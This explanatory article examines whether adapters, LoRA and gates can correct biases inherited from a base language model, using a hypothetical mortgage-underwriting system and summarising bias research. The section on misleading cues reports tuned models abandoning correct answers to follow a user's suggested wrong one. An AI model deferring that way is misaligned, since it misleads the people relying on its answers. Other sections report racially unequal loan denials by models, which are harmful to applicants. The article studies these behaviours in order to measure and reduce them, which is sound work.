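# Can adapters and gates correct biases inherited from a base language model?

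## What are adapters, gates and inherited biases?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it becomes good at guessing the next word (or, in older models such as Google's BERT, a blanked-out word). This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Pretraining rewards only good guesses, so the model learns stereotypes along with grammar. *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* (Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš, 2021) gives the example that, in ordinary text, words like "man" and "son" appear near "doctor" and "programmer" more often than "woman" and "daughter" do, and the weights come to encode that association.

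A bank that wants software to read mortgage applications and recommend whether to approve them would probably fine-tune an existing language model rather than pretrain its own. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here perhaps some thousands of past loan files. This imaginary underwriting model is the running example. If it treats some applicants worse than others, and the base model already had that tendency, visibly or not, the bias is inherited. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes latent bias, a pattern acquired in pretraining, from observed bias, the form that pattern takes in the model's answers. Its experiments suggest that pretraining is the main source of the biases studied.

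Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computation, and each new task needs its own copy of the whole model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, one copy is 350 gigabytes. The common alternative is to freeze the pretrained weights (leave them unchanged) and train a small added module, such as an adapter or a gate. Whether such a small module can correct biases inherited from the frozen model depends on how it can change the model's computation.

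### Layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal structure. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then revises these vectors in two steps. First, an attention sub-layer moves information between tokens, so the vector for "applicant" can reflect the income figure three lines earlier. Then a feed-forward sub-layer processes each token's vector separately. A skip connection around each sub-layer adds the sub-layer's input to its output, so each step adjusts the vector instead of replacing it.

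The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state, written h. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. In the underwriting model, the hidden state of an application's last token contains information from everything before it, including name, income, credit score and address. A final component, the head, turns that vector into scores for "approve" and "deny". The head can give little weight to information that the hidden state still contains, which matters when defining "corrected".

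### Three modules and a switch

The bottleneck adapter computes a correction from the hidden state and adds it:

h + U·g(D·h)

The matrix D maps h to a much shorter vector, g is a fixed nonlinear function, and the matrix U expands the result back to full length. Within the adapter, only D and U are trained. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put two such adapters in every transformer layer, one after the attention sub-layer and one after the feed-forward sub-layer, both before the skip connection adds the sub-layer's input back. They start D and U near zero, so the adapted model begins as an almost exact copy of the base model. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, their adapters scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while adding 3.6% new weights per task. The base model is not completely frozen, because Houlsby and colleagues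 also retrain the layers' normalisation parameters, along with the output head.

Lauscher and colleagues use adapters to reduce gender bias in BERT. They place one in each layer, after the feed-forward sub-layer. Each adapter compresses BERT's 768 numbers to 48 and has roughly 75,000 trainable numbers.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works on the weights and not directly on the hidden state. A layer's computations are largely multiplications by weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W frozen and adds a second matrix, the product of two thin ones:

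W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, sets how many independent directions the correction can use. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *LoRA* that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers. At rank two, B and A together hold about 49,000 weights, compared with about 151 million in a square matrix of that size. B starts at zero, so training again begins from the base model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention sub-layers, though the method doesn't require this. After training, an engineer can compute W + BA once and store the sum, so the finished system has no separate module and runs as fast as the original. Subtracting BA recovers W. Some authors use "adapter" only for the bottleneck design, but here, for convenience, it has the wider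 meaning used in *Adapters* (2023), a software library that covers many such methods, and includes LoRA.

A gate multiplies where an adapter adds:

h ⊙ g(h)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication element by element, and g is a small trained network, unrelated to the fixed function in the adapter formula. It reads h and outputs a vector of the same length, with every entry between 0 and 1. An entry of 1 leaves the corresponding number in h unchanged, and an entry near 0 reduces it to almost nothing. The gate can therefore shrink an entry of the hidden state, but it cannot reverse the entry's sign or make a zero entry nonzero. In *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024) place one gate after each transformer layer. They train it to hold back information about a protected attribute, a characteristic such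 as gender or age that should not influence the decision, while letting through what the task needs. The base is not always frozen in this design either. Masoudian and colleagues freeze the task-related weights, which may be the whole language model, while the gate learns, but they train those weights on the task beforehand or in alternation with the gate.

People also use "gate" for a switch that decides whether a correction applies at all. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of gate with adapters that teach a frozen model to handle audio. If an adapter's correction is A(h), the layer passes on h + A(h) when the gate is 1 and plain h when it is 0. The gate is 1 only when the input contains audio. Otherwise the adapter never runs, and the output matches the base model's bit for bit. The paper contrasts this with LoRA, and the contrast is useful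 well beyond audio. LoRA also freezes the old weights, but its update BA takes part in the computation for every input, so the model's behaviour can change on any input, including those the training was not meant to affect.

Bias is harder to detect than audio, so a switch for bias generally has to be learned. In *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a simple classifier reads the last token's hidden state at a middle layer and estimates whether the model is about to give a stereotyped answer. One of the paper's questions describes a planned meeting between a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old and asks who forgot about it; the right answer is that there is not enough information. If the classifier detects bias, the system adds a fixed correcting vector to the hidden state. Otherwise, it leaves the hidden state unchanged. The classifier therefore limits how well the correction can work, since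 any biased answer it misses goes uncorrected.

*Adaptive Utilization of Low-Rank Adaptation via Conditioned Gating* (2026) applies a gate to LoRA's components at each token, so the strength of the correction varies with the input. When every gate value is 1, the method is equivalent to ordinary LoRA.

### Three things called bias

The most familiar kind is social bias, which includes stereotypes and unequal treatment of people by group. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested for it on a task almost identical to the running example. The researchers showed each real US mortgage application to a model twice, once with data from its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed identical. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood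 version significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct denied 54.7% of applications with data from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications with data from mostly White ones. The swap also changed the neighbourhood's relative income, but the researchers matched that closely, so it seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. The result doesn't establish that the models inherited the bias from their base models, because all four had already been fine-tuned. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for finance showed the same kind of gap in the same New York comparison, 50.4% against 37.3%, which suggests inheritance.

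A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement, a pattern psychologists first described in people. In one such bias, the framing effect, two descriptions of the same fact lead to different decisions. An underwriting model with this bias might respond differently to "an 80% chance of repaying" and "a 20% chance of not repaying". *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on paired wordings like these in 240 scenarios from finance, healthcare and other fields. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases were reversals between yes and no. Still, if the bank sends uncertain applications to a human reviewer, wording alone could determine which applications get reviewed.

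Anchoring, another cognitive bias, is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. In a test that Itzhak and colleagues used, the neutral prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate to a given purpose, and the anchored prompt first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. The bias score is the normalised difference between the two answers. Such scores need careful interpretation, because relying on the only number available may be rational, as Bose (2026) points out in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. He found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B showed no anchoring on facts it knew and almost total anchoring on quantities he had invented.

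The remaining kind of inherited bias covers systematic errors and gaps in knowledge, which need not involve a group of people or a quirk of reasoning. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on mortgage paperwork, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly treated all wire transfers as international. Such errors tend to repeat. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong on a second set of documents after getting it wrong on the first set as after getting it right.

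A gap, by contrast, is missing knowledge. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a benchmark of facts about Nigeria, found that models tested in English answered about half of the questions on the United States and the United Kingdom correctly, and scored 30 points lower on Nigeria. *CARTE* (2026), a similar benchmark for the regions of France, found the same order of regions, from best known to least known, in three families of models, and attributes this to how well the pretraining data covers each region. For the bank, a gap like this could mean poorer judgements about property in places that few people write about.

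These categories overlap in practice. Toles and colleagues also asked seven models which deposits in a bank statement could have come from abroad. The models flagged deposits from senders with English names 15.7% of the time and those from senders with non-English names 74.0% of the time. This probably reflects both a bad rule of thumb about banking and a stereotype about foreigners. The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. In unequal treatment and framing effects, the model responds to a name or turn of phrase it should ignore, so a module could in principle fix them by making the model less sensitive to it, whereas a missing fact about Nigeria has to be supplied.

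### What "corrected" can mean

Suppose the bank trains an adapter and says it has corrected the underwriting model's racial bias. In the weakest sense, this means the model's answers changed on the prompts the bank tested. Its staff wrote pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, found a gap in approvals, trained the adapter, and saw the gap close.

A stronger claim is that the change holds on indirect and unseen prompts. A prompt may signal race through a neighbourhood rather than a name, and bias may appear in an output other than the decision. Agarwal and colleagues found an example in Mistral-7B. A check of approval rates alone would have passed this model, the only one of their four with almost no gap in denial rates. But when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to give more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version, and the difference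 was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. The applicant has to address those reasons before applying again.

A still stronger claim is that the bias has been removed, meaning that its internal basis is gone. Suppression only keeps the bias out of the answers while that basis remains. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) compared mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The models they tested approved both groups equally, yet the average difference between the two groups' hidden states grew from layer to layer. They describe this as "suppression, rather than elimination". Their steering experiment supports that description, because decisions changed when they added the group difference back into the hidden states at certain layers. The difference in hidden states would not be enough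 evidence by itself, since any model that can read a name must represent it somehow. A test for removal should therefore look for group information that can still affect the decision, not for every trace of a name.

In the most demanding sense, a correction must survive further training. Banks update their systems, and each update is another round of fine-tuning that may undo the previous one. Lauscher and colleagues call one version of this "fairness forgetting", in which a debiased model loses its fairness while learning a new task. A bias that is only suppressed might stay suppressed through many updates, and even a removed bias could return if the new training data contained the same pattern. Loan files may well contain it. According to federal figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, US lenders in 2023 denied 16.6% of Black applicants for the most common type of home purchase loan and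 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, and a disparity remains after accounting for credit score, income and debt.

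## Which biases come from the base model, and which from later training?

A bank usually starts with a base model that the developer has already instruction-tuned, or fine-tuned on example requests paired with good answers. Many developers then add preference training, in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Together, these stages are called post-training, or alignment tuning. The bank then trains the model on its own loan files. A bias in the finished underwriting model could have entered at any of these points.

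Researchers can test where a bias comes from by measuring it before and after each training stage. But base models are bad at answering questions, so a bias they already have may not show until later training teaches them to answer.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues compared models that had all gone through instruction tuning. They chose two base models with public instruction data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's dataset is Tulu-2, a curated set of multi-turn dialogues, and T5's is Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-turn format. They then tuned each base model on both datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. If instruction data creates the biases, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after tuning on the same dataset. If pretraining creates them, OLMo should show similar biases whether it is tuned on Flan or Tulu-2.

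They chose this pair because some of its biases run in opposite directions. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from -1 to 1, where positive scores match the human bias, both base models scored close to zero on one version of the test (0.04 for OLMo and -0.03 for T5). After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored -0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

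To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, with ranks between 64 and 512, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. They first checked that LoRA achieved at least 85% of the original tuning's improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then trained twelve models, one for each combination of two base models, two datasets and three random seeds, and tested them for 32 cognitive biases.

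Each model then becomes a list of 32 scores, and the silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping fits those lists. For one model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the other group. Its silhouette is

(b - a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the grouping is the average over all models. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no grouping at all. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Most OLMo-based models also kept OLMo's negative direction on the biases that had separated the pair, and most T5-based models kept T5's positive one, whichever dataset they had trained on.

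The base model matters more than the instruction data, but both influences are fairly weak, so pretraining is the main source only in a relative sense. The score of 0.104 is low, and models from different bases were on average only about 12% farther apart than models from the same base. Some of the remaining variation is noise from the random seeds. Even after averaging over three seeds, the bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original models (0.49 for OLMo, 0.59 for T5). With one score per test scenario instead of one per bias, the gap narrowed to 0.066 for grouping by base model against 0.034 for grouping by instruction data, and grouping by instruction data also beat chance.

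Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge a confound. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data (T5 has a separate component for reading the input, and OLMo doesn't), so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible. A second comparison helps somewhat. It used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are much closer to each other in design. Other developers had already fully fine-tuned both on Tulu-2 or on another dataset, ShareGPT, and these models again grouped by base. Because they were fully fine-tuned, the result also answers the worry that a small LoRA adapter may lack the capacity to move a model far from its base.

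The confound matters less for the bank than for science, because the bank can't change the pretraining data or the architecture of a model it downloads and inherits the effects of both.

### Stereotypes appear early and stay

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares social bias in 25 models that have the same architecture and a billion weights each, but were pretrained on different mixtures of text. Each test pairs a stereotyped sentence with an alternative, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so an unbiased model would score 50%.

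Changing the data moved the overall scores by only a few points. In one series of mixtures, scores on the StereoSet benchmark ranged from 61.0% to 63.5%, with no steady trend. Removing text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Models seem to learn roughly the same stereotypes from any ordinary web corpus. This makes it slightly less likely that the text alone explains the difference between OLMo and T5, though the data may well affect cognitive biases differently from stereotypes.

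Yahia and colleagues also followed models through training, using more than 780 saved checkpoints in all. The smallest OLMo 2 model acquired most of its measured bias in the first 7% of pretraining, while it was still learning basic language skills. In the same period, its preferences came to correlate with how often the stereotyped words occur together in the training text. The overall scores hardly changed in the rest of pretraining or in post-training.

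A bias score could stay the same even if the model's internal representation of the bias changed. To check for this, the researchers used activation patching. They added random noise to the vectors for the group word ("Italy", say), which disrupts the model's preference, and then restored a clean hidden state at one position and layer to see how much of the preference came back. They took the clean state either from the same model or from its base or post-trained counterpart. In all three model families they tested, a hidden state from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own state did, and the same was true when they patched post-trained states into the base model. Post-training changed the strength of some stereotypes (those about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2) but apparently left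 the underlying representation in place.

Two other comparisons also suggest that later training largely preserves the pattern of bias. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the distribution of bias-related neurons barely changed across eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but it had no pretraining checkpoint, so the effect of the earliest stage of post-training is unknown. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model by testing which of two occupations each version links to "he" or "she". Across 40 occupations, the gender leanings of the two versions correlated at 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. These correlations show that the pattern survived, but they don't measure the size of the bias, since halving every stereotype would leave the correlation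 at 1. The average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon.

These tests mostly measure the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, rather than its decisions. A model can assign higher probability to stereotyped sentences and still approve applicants from both groups equally, much like the mortgage models that Tripathy and Buckmann examined.

### Following a misleading cue

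Biases triggered by misleading cues look quite different. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a multiple-choice question comes with such a cue. The user may say "I think the answer is C", or the prompt may contain an irrelevant fact, wrongly answered examples or a fake earlier reply from the model. In an underwriting system, the equivalent might be a loan officer's note saying that the application looks weak.

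The researchers asked each question with and without the cue. They counted a pair as flipped if the model answered correctly without the cue but gave the cued wrong answer with it, and as resisted if it answered correctly both times. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models.

| Model family | Base: flipped / resisted | Base: share flipped | Tuned: flipped / resisted | Tuned: share flipped |
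|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 / 3,162 | 0.3% | 5,953 / 6,733 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 / 3,925 | 1.6% | 5,222 / 11,236 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 / 1,342 | 6.6% | 5,626 / 5,664 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 / 3,427 | 7.6% | 7,146 / 3,900 | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 / 4,668 | 54% | 3,677 / 11,906 | 24% |

Gupta and colleagues report that four of the five base models flipped on roughly 0.2–4% as many pairs as their tuned versions. This comparison of counts exaggerates the difference, because the base models answered far fewer questions correctly and so had fewer chances to flip. Going by the shares in the table, the base models flipped about 1–13% as often, which is still a very large gap. Part of that gap may come from the prompt format. The base models received the same prompts as the tuned ones, and on one type of cue most of them rarely produced a usable answer letter. The questions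 they did answer correctly may have been easy ones, on which a cue has less effect.

For OLMo-2, the researchers could also test the intermediate training stages. Among questions the model could answer, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised instruction tuning, before any preference training. This is only one model, but the result suggests that ordinary instruction tuning is enough to produce the problem.

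Qwen is an exception, since its base model flips more often than its tuned version. Its developers reported using earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but couldn't test it. If this is the cause, a base model can acquire biases from instruction-tuned models by training on their output, which makes it harder to tell whether a bias originated in pretraining or in instruction tuning.

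A base model might also represent the cue's influence internally without acting on it. To find out, the researchers looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates prompts on which the model flipped from those on which it resisted. In a tuned model, this is easy to compute by averaging the hidden states for each group and subtracting one average from the other. Most base models flip too rarely for that, so the researchers grouped the prompts by whether the tuned model had flipped or resisted, ran them through the base model, and built a probe from the base model's hidden states.

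The probe's score is how often it ranks a flipped prompt above a resisted one, with 0.5 as chance. A control repeated the procedure without the cues, in case the flipped questions were simply harder. Excluding Qwen, the average score across five of the cue types was 0.54 in the base models with the cue and 0.52 without it, compared with 0.73 in the tuned models. The cue made a much larger difference in the base models when it was an explicit suggestion from the user, with scores of 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. So the base models do represent a suggestion such as "I think the answer is C", even though it seldom changes their answers. There is little sign of a hidden bias for the other cues, but the probe could miss one, because it tests for whatever makes the tuned model flip, and a base model might represent its own susceptibility in some other way.

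The same directions can also steer a tuned model. Subtracting the direction from the model's hidden states corrected 7–20% of the cue-induced errors, depending on the model, and kept at least 90% of the already correct answers. Subtracting a random direction of the same strength corrected under 5% of the errors. This shows that the direction has a causal role in the answer, although subtracting it still leaves at least 80% of the errors uncorrected.

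### Do the two results conflict?

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of bias, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning is. These conclusions can both be true because the two groups studied different questions. The cross-tuning experiment examined why one tuned model's biases differ from another's, while the cue experiment examined why a tuned model has a bias that its own base model mostly lacks. The scores for belief bias are consistent with both conclusions. OLMo and T5 both started near zero, instruction tuning moved them far from it, and the base model largely determined the direction.

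*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares how well base and post-trained versions of the same models predict human perspectives. It finds that post-training increased the systematic part of the error and sharply reduced the random part. The paper calls this soft evidence, but it offers some further support for the idea that later training makes a model's tendencies more consistent, and therefore easier to see.

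The two experiments also test different biases. Anchoring and framing concern how a model weighs information, whereas most of the cues in the other experiment test how far it defers to its prompt, and deferring to the prompt is close to what instruction tuning teaches. The two kinds of bias may well come from different stages of training. Cross-tuning several base models and then measuring how often they follow misleading cues would settle the question, but neither group did this.

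### How much later training does it take?

Reward models provide the best evidence of how much training it takes to overwrite a bias inherited from the base model. A reward model is a language model retrained to score answers. Developers use these scores to train other models, so any bias in the reward model can spread to them.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and those built on Google's Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models.

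They then trained their own reward models from both families, using the same data and the same rank-32 LoRA adapters. On about 77,000 preference pairs (two answers, with a label for the better one), the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. When they varied the dataset size, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the Llama ones at the largest dataset size tested.

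This is the closest thing in the literature to the bank's situation, a small adapter trained on top of someone else's model, and the result isn't encouraging. However, Christian and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so their training experiment alone shows only inheritance from those models, and the word probabilities are the only evidence connecting it to pretraining. They also trained only with LoRA, so we don't know whether full fine-tuning would have closed the gap sooner. Finally, the preference data wasn't designed to correct this particular difference, and correcting a bias with data aimed directly at it might take far fewer examples.

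### The dispute over bias transfer

The bank's loan files are another possible source of bias, and on this point older research seems to contradict much of the above. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that social biases learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and separately to flag toxic comments. In the biographies task, the model correctly identified surgeons 1.3 times as often when the person used "he".

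Reducing the bias in the pretrained model did not reduce that gap, which suggests that the gap did not come from pretraining. The researchers removed gender associations from the model's word representations, added random noise to them, and replaced the pretrained weights with random ones. The pattern across occupations stayed almost the same each time, and with random weights its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93. A regression linked the gap to the fine-tuning data instead. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the relative accuracy for women, while the bias measured in the pretrained model had almost no effect.

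Changing the fine-tuning data also failed to remove the biases. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left the pattern nearly unchanged. In the toxicity task, the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay", but the pretrained model still ended up with almost the same biases (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern). For a model that started from random weights, the correlation was only 0.09.

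Steed and colleagues put most weight on the fine-tuning data. Another reading seems to fit the toxicity results better. The internet text used in pretraining and the comments used in fine-tuning contain much the same prejudices, so a model can learn them from either source even if the other is removed. If that reading is right, it makes little sense to ask what share of the bias each source caused.

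*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeats these tests on BERT. Balancing the pronouns again did nothing, but removing proxies, words that hint at gender without stating it, worked better. The researchers searched BERT's vocabulary for words whose representations lay close to "he" or "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. For the pretrained model, the gap then shrank in every occupation. The title overstates this result. Deleting the words removes the hints as well as anything the model might have learned from them, so the experiment can't show that the bias came from the fine-tuning data. A bank also can't always delete proxies, because an address is a proxy for race but is needed to value a property.

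Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies found little bias transfer partly because they measured bias differently before and after adaptation. Using the same measure for both, they found correlations of at least 0.94 between a model's gender leanings before and after prompting it to do a task. This doesn't refute the RoBERTa results, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and so can't alter what the model already learned, as fine-tuning can. But it does show that a bank that only prompts a model should expect to inherit that model's biases largely intact.

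### What each origin means for a module trained on top

If the underwriting model's bias is a stereotype from pretraining, the hidden states that reach the bank's adapter already contain the association, and post-training probably hasn't removed it. Training the adapter only to predict loan decisions doesn't push it to counteract the association, and if past decisions show the same pattern, training will reward the adapter for using it. The bank would need training data aimed at the bias, perhaps a lot of it. It could also switch to a different base model, which is fairly easy to explore because the bank can train the same small adapter on two or three base models and compare the results.

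A tendency to follow misleading cues calls for a different approach, since in most model families it seems to arise in instruction tuning. If the bank starts from an instruction-tuned model, the tendency is already in the frozen weights. The bank could instead start from the base model and do the instruction tuning itself, with examples that teach the model to ignore irrelevant hints. If it used LoRA for this and a new bias appeared, it could subtract the update and try again. It should also test each kind of cue separately, because Gupta and colleagues found that an explicit suggestion and a fake earlier answer correspond to different directions in the hidden states. In Llama, the two directions point partly opposite ways. On the two models where they tried it, steering with the direction for one cue reduced errors from other cues, but less than each cue's own direction did.

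When the loan files are the source of the bias, it enters through the module, and freezing the base model doesn't prevent it. The bank has to change the data or the training objective. If pretraining is also a source of the bias, as it probably is for race and gender, cleaning the files won't be enough. Later training can also worsen inherited bias, since preference training can amplify a slight bias and alignment can increase implicit racial bias.

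To find out which case it faces, the bank can run the same paired applications through the base model, the instruction-tuned model and its own finished system. A gap that first appears in the finished system suggests that the loan files caused it, but the training may only have brought out a tendency the model already had. Training the same module on a second base model would help to distinguish these explanations. If the gap appears there too, with the same direction and about the same size, either the loan files are responsible or both base models learned the same stereotype. Training again on loan files without the pattern could show which.

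## How much can a small module change about what a frozen model knows?

Once the bank has traced a bias to the base model, it must still find out whether a small module can correct it. A typical LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 42 million weights, or about 0.5% as many. Whether that is enough depends on the correction. Making the model ignore an applicant's name may take few weights, while teaching it the property market of a whole region could take many more.

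### What an adapter can do in principle

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out how high LoRA's rank must be to turn one network into another. Their simplest case is a linear network, which only multiplies its input by one matrix after another. The frozen network has L layers, and its overall effect is the product of their matrices:

W_L ··· W_2 W_1

The target, meaning the network someone would like to have instead, is a single matrix T of the same size. The error is the difference between them:

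E = T − W_L ··· W_2 W_1

A LoRA update of rank R in one layer changes the product by a matrix of rank R at most. The changes from all L layers add up, so together they can change the product by a matrix of rank up to RL. The adapted network can therefore match the target exactly once

R ≥ rank(E) / L

with the right-hand side rounded up. If the rank is lower than that, the best adapters remove the RL largest components of the error and leave the rest. The proof assumes that all the frozen matrices are invertible, and that their product stays invertible after certain partial corrections. These are mild conditions, which random matrices meet with probability 1.

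In a network with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the error has a rank of at most 4,096, so adapters of rank 128 are always enough. But together those adapters have 33.6 million weights, twice as many as the target matrix, so in the worst case LoRA saves no weights compared with writing out the target from scratch. It saves many when the error has low rank. If a linear network's only fault is that it responds to one direction in its input, such as a direction for gender, the error has rank one, and a single rank-one adapter can fix it. Biases in real models are unlikely to be that simple.

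Zeng and Lee extend the result to networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Their proof divides the frozen layers into groups and makes each group imitate one layer of the target. It also requires training the constants that each layer adds to its output, which LoRA users often leave frozen. When a transformer and its target are the same size, a rank of half the vector length is enough, or 2,048 in the example above. The transformer proof leaves out skip connections, so it doesn't strictly cover the models discussed here.

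These theorems show only that suitable adapters exist, not that training will find them. In small tests with vectors of 16 numbers, ordinary training did about as well as Zeng and Lee's construction on linear networks and better at low ranks on ReLU networks, though they suspect that current training methods sometimes miss the best adapter. The bank also doesn't have the target. It has thousands of loan files and perhaps some pairs of test applications, and many networks would fit those equally well.

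### What a later module cannot recover

Size doesn't help if the information is already gone. Suppose two different applications, x and x′, produce the same hidden state h at layer 20. Whatever function f the rest of the system computes, it receives the same input both times:

if h(x) = h(x′), then f(h(x)) = f(h(x′))

So no adapter, gate or output head that works only on this hidden state, or on what later layers compute from it, can distinguish the two applications. The theorem for linear networks avoids this problem by assuming invertible matrices, which never send two different inputs to the same output. ReLU can, because it turns every negative number into zero. Zeng and Lee show that if the first layer of a ReLU network has random weights and stays frozen, then with probability 1 no retraining of the remaining layers can make the network match even a one-layer target exactly. LoRA can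 match the target with far fewer trainable weights, because it changes the first layer too.

Complete loss is probably rare in a real transformer, since skip connections pass earlier vectors forward and a hidden state has thousands of numbers that can encode a distinction. A more realistic problem arises when the output head reads only the application's last token. If the attention sub-layers haven't moved some detail of the applicant's employment history into that token's vector, retraining the head won't recover it. An adapter in the earlier layers might, because it can change what attention moves.

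An adapter can supply facts that the base model lacks. The names of two villages normally produce different hidden states even if the base model has no facts about either place, so an adapter can store a fact about each village in its own weights and add it when the name appears. The adapter's capacity limits how many facts it can store.

### How many bits fit in an adapter

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters on meaningless text. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, which the researchers drew at random from a list of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Because there are no patterns to learn, the model can beat chance only by storing the sequence itself. If the adapted model gives a sequence the probability p, the number of bits it has stored is

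max(0, 704 + log₂ p)

The adapter's capacity is the largest total the researchers found across training sets of different sizes. As a check, they also scored sequences the model had never seen, and each scored under 0.25 bits.

Most of the experiments used a very small language model with 2.2 million weights, because the adapters needed up to 256,000 training steps before the amount they stored levelled off.

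| What the researchers trained | Trainable weights | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Rank-one adapters on two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. Adapters on Pythia, an older model family, stored less, 0.7 to 1.3 bits per weight after the same short training. This is partly because a pretrained model starts with confident wrong predictions about random text, which the adapter has to override before it stores anything measurable. Two of the three Pythia models started much further behind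 than Qwen.

How much an adapter stores depends heavily on where it sits. With about 37,000 weights each, the feed-forward adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much, although the attention adapter there was sensitive to training settings, which may exaggerate the gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter changes a token's hidden state directly, whereas an attention adapter acts only through averages over earlier tokens. A bank that copied Hu and colleagues' attention-only design would therefore store much less.

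Pretraining the base model doesn't seem to increase how much an adapter can store. Once the researchers let training adjust the overall scale of the output scores, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on a frozen model with random weights and 2.96 on the pretrained version. The result may be different for facts about the world than for random tokens, because an adapter can build on related facts that the base model already has.

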